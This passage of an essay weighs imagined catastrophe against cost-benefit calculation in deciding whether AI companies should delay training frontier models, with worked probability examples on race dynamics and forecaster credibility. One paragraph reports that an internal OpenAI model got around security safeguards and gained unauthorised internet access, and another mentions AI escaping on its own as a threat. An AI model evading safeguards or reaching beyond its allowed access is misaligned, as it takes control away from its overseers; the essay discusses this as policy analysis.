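The lack of past cases is a problem for both methods. Jones calls the two yearly risks in his first model "completely made up", and anyone who calculates the value of a delay has to guess how much safer it would make the AI. Dupuy's objections to calculation have some force here. Picturing a disaster requires no statistics, so doomsaying can make an unprecedented danger feel real. But the picture is also a guess, and it can draw attention to the wrong danger. A company that imagines an AI escaping by itself may neglect the risk that thieves steal the weights.

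A company that delays training can start later, whereas extinction is permanent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a planned system has a fatal flaw, and that a year of tests would have a 50 per cent chance of finding such a flaw in time. Waiting then cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, fifty times the reduction needed. A doomsayer can make people feel how final extinction would be. But a strict believer in projected time cannot value keeping a choice open, because projected time allows only one possible future.

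Rivals who do not share the belief make both methods harder to use. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley considers a company that expects things to go well 80 per cent of the time if it builds the technology and 60 per cent of the time if a competitor does. He concludes that the company should not stop alone. On the same figures, a short delay that makes the company's own AI half a percentage point safer does more harm than good if it raises the chance that the competitor builds it first by more than about 2.5 points. The weakness of this reasoning is that every company can use it, since each is likely to trust itself more than the others.

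A doomsayer would need every competitor to accept her picture of the future. If only one did, its managers might decide that the catastrophe would come from another laboratory and that their own restraint was useless. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies describe intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. They already believe in the danger, but they lack a way to rely on one another to slow down.

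A delay can also influence rivals. Suppose Anthropic's example raises the chance of an industry-wide slowdown by 1 percentage point, and the slowdown would cut the risk of extinction by 5 points. The expected reduction in risk is then 0.05 points, about seventy times what is needed to justify losing two and a half days. Amodei hopes for this kind of effect, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for this.

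It is still hard to tell who is right. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence in an essay published the same day as Amodei's. But OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

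Calculation accounts for the benefits lost by waiting better than doomsaying does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A doomsayer describes only the future she wants to avoid, so she leaves out the patients who would die during a delay. A calculation can include them, as the one behind the figure of 0.6 points did. But it can also lead to conclusions that many people find monstrous, such as accepting a one in four chance of extinction in return for longer lives. Someone who rejects that gamble can still calculate, but has to say which assumption is wrong, perhaps the low value the calculation places on people not yet born.

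Forecasters who give probabilities also lose less credibility than prophets who claim certainty when a date passes without a catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2036, another gives 1 per cent, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If 2036 passes safely, the listener's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50 to about 45 per cent, because that forecaster had also said the world would probably survive. A prophet who had said that catastrophe was certain by 2036 would lose all credibility, unless he had added "barring an accident".

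### Using doomsaying to motivate and calculation to choose

People could combine the two methods by using Dupuy's exercise to make themselves take the danger seriously and then using a calculation to decide what to do about it. Businesses already do something similar in what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem. A team about to start a project assumes that the project has failed, and each member writes down why. This gives the team a list of causes it can try to remove, which Noah's neighbours did not get from his mourning.

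Taking Dupuy's theory literally would make it incompatible with the cost-benefit calculation, because delaying training cannot reduce the risk of a fixed extinction, and the calculation would then favor starting at once. Amodei's view fits the calculation better. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks people's choices change the odds. He also accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. The remaining risk resembles Dupuy's epsilon, the small chance that prevention fails, but Amodei treats it as a reason for care and does not need it to keep the threat credible.

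One person can honestly use both doomsaying and cost-benefit analysis if she only imagines that the catastrophe is certain. A surgeon may picture a patient dying, check the equipment again, and then truthfully tell the family that the risk is 2 per cent. She would be dishonest if she told them he was certain to die so that they would follow her instructions. An AI company would be equally dishonest if it told the public that catastrophe was inevitable while using 10 per cent in its own planning, and one leaked document could destroy its credibility. Giving the two tasks to different people does not solve this if the campaigners say things that the analysts know to be false.

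The exercise also risks self-deception. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely after imagining it, so managers who had just looked back on the end of the world might raise their estimate from 10 to 30 per cent without having learned anything. They could write down their estimates beforehand, or leave the estimating to colleagues who had not taken part. It would also be fair to imagine the harm a delay could cause. Someone considering a year's delay could mourn a patient who dies a month before the cure arrives, just as Noah mourned the victims of a flood.

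Anthropic's practical test comes in January. Before then, its managers could write down what the security and alignment work must achieve for training to begin, and how much longer they would wait for it. Picturing the catastrophe might make them less willing to lower that standard if a competitor releases a better model over Christmas.
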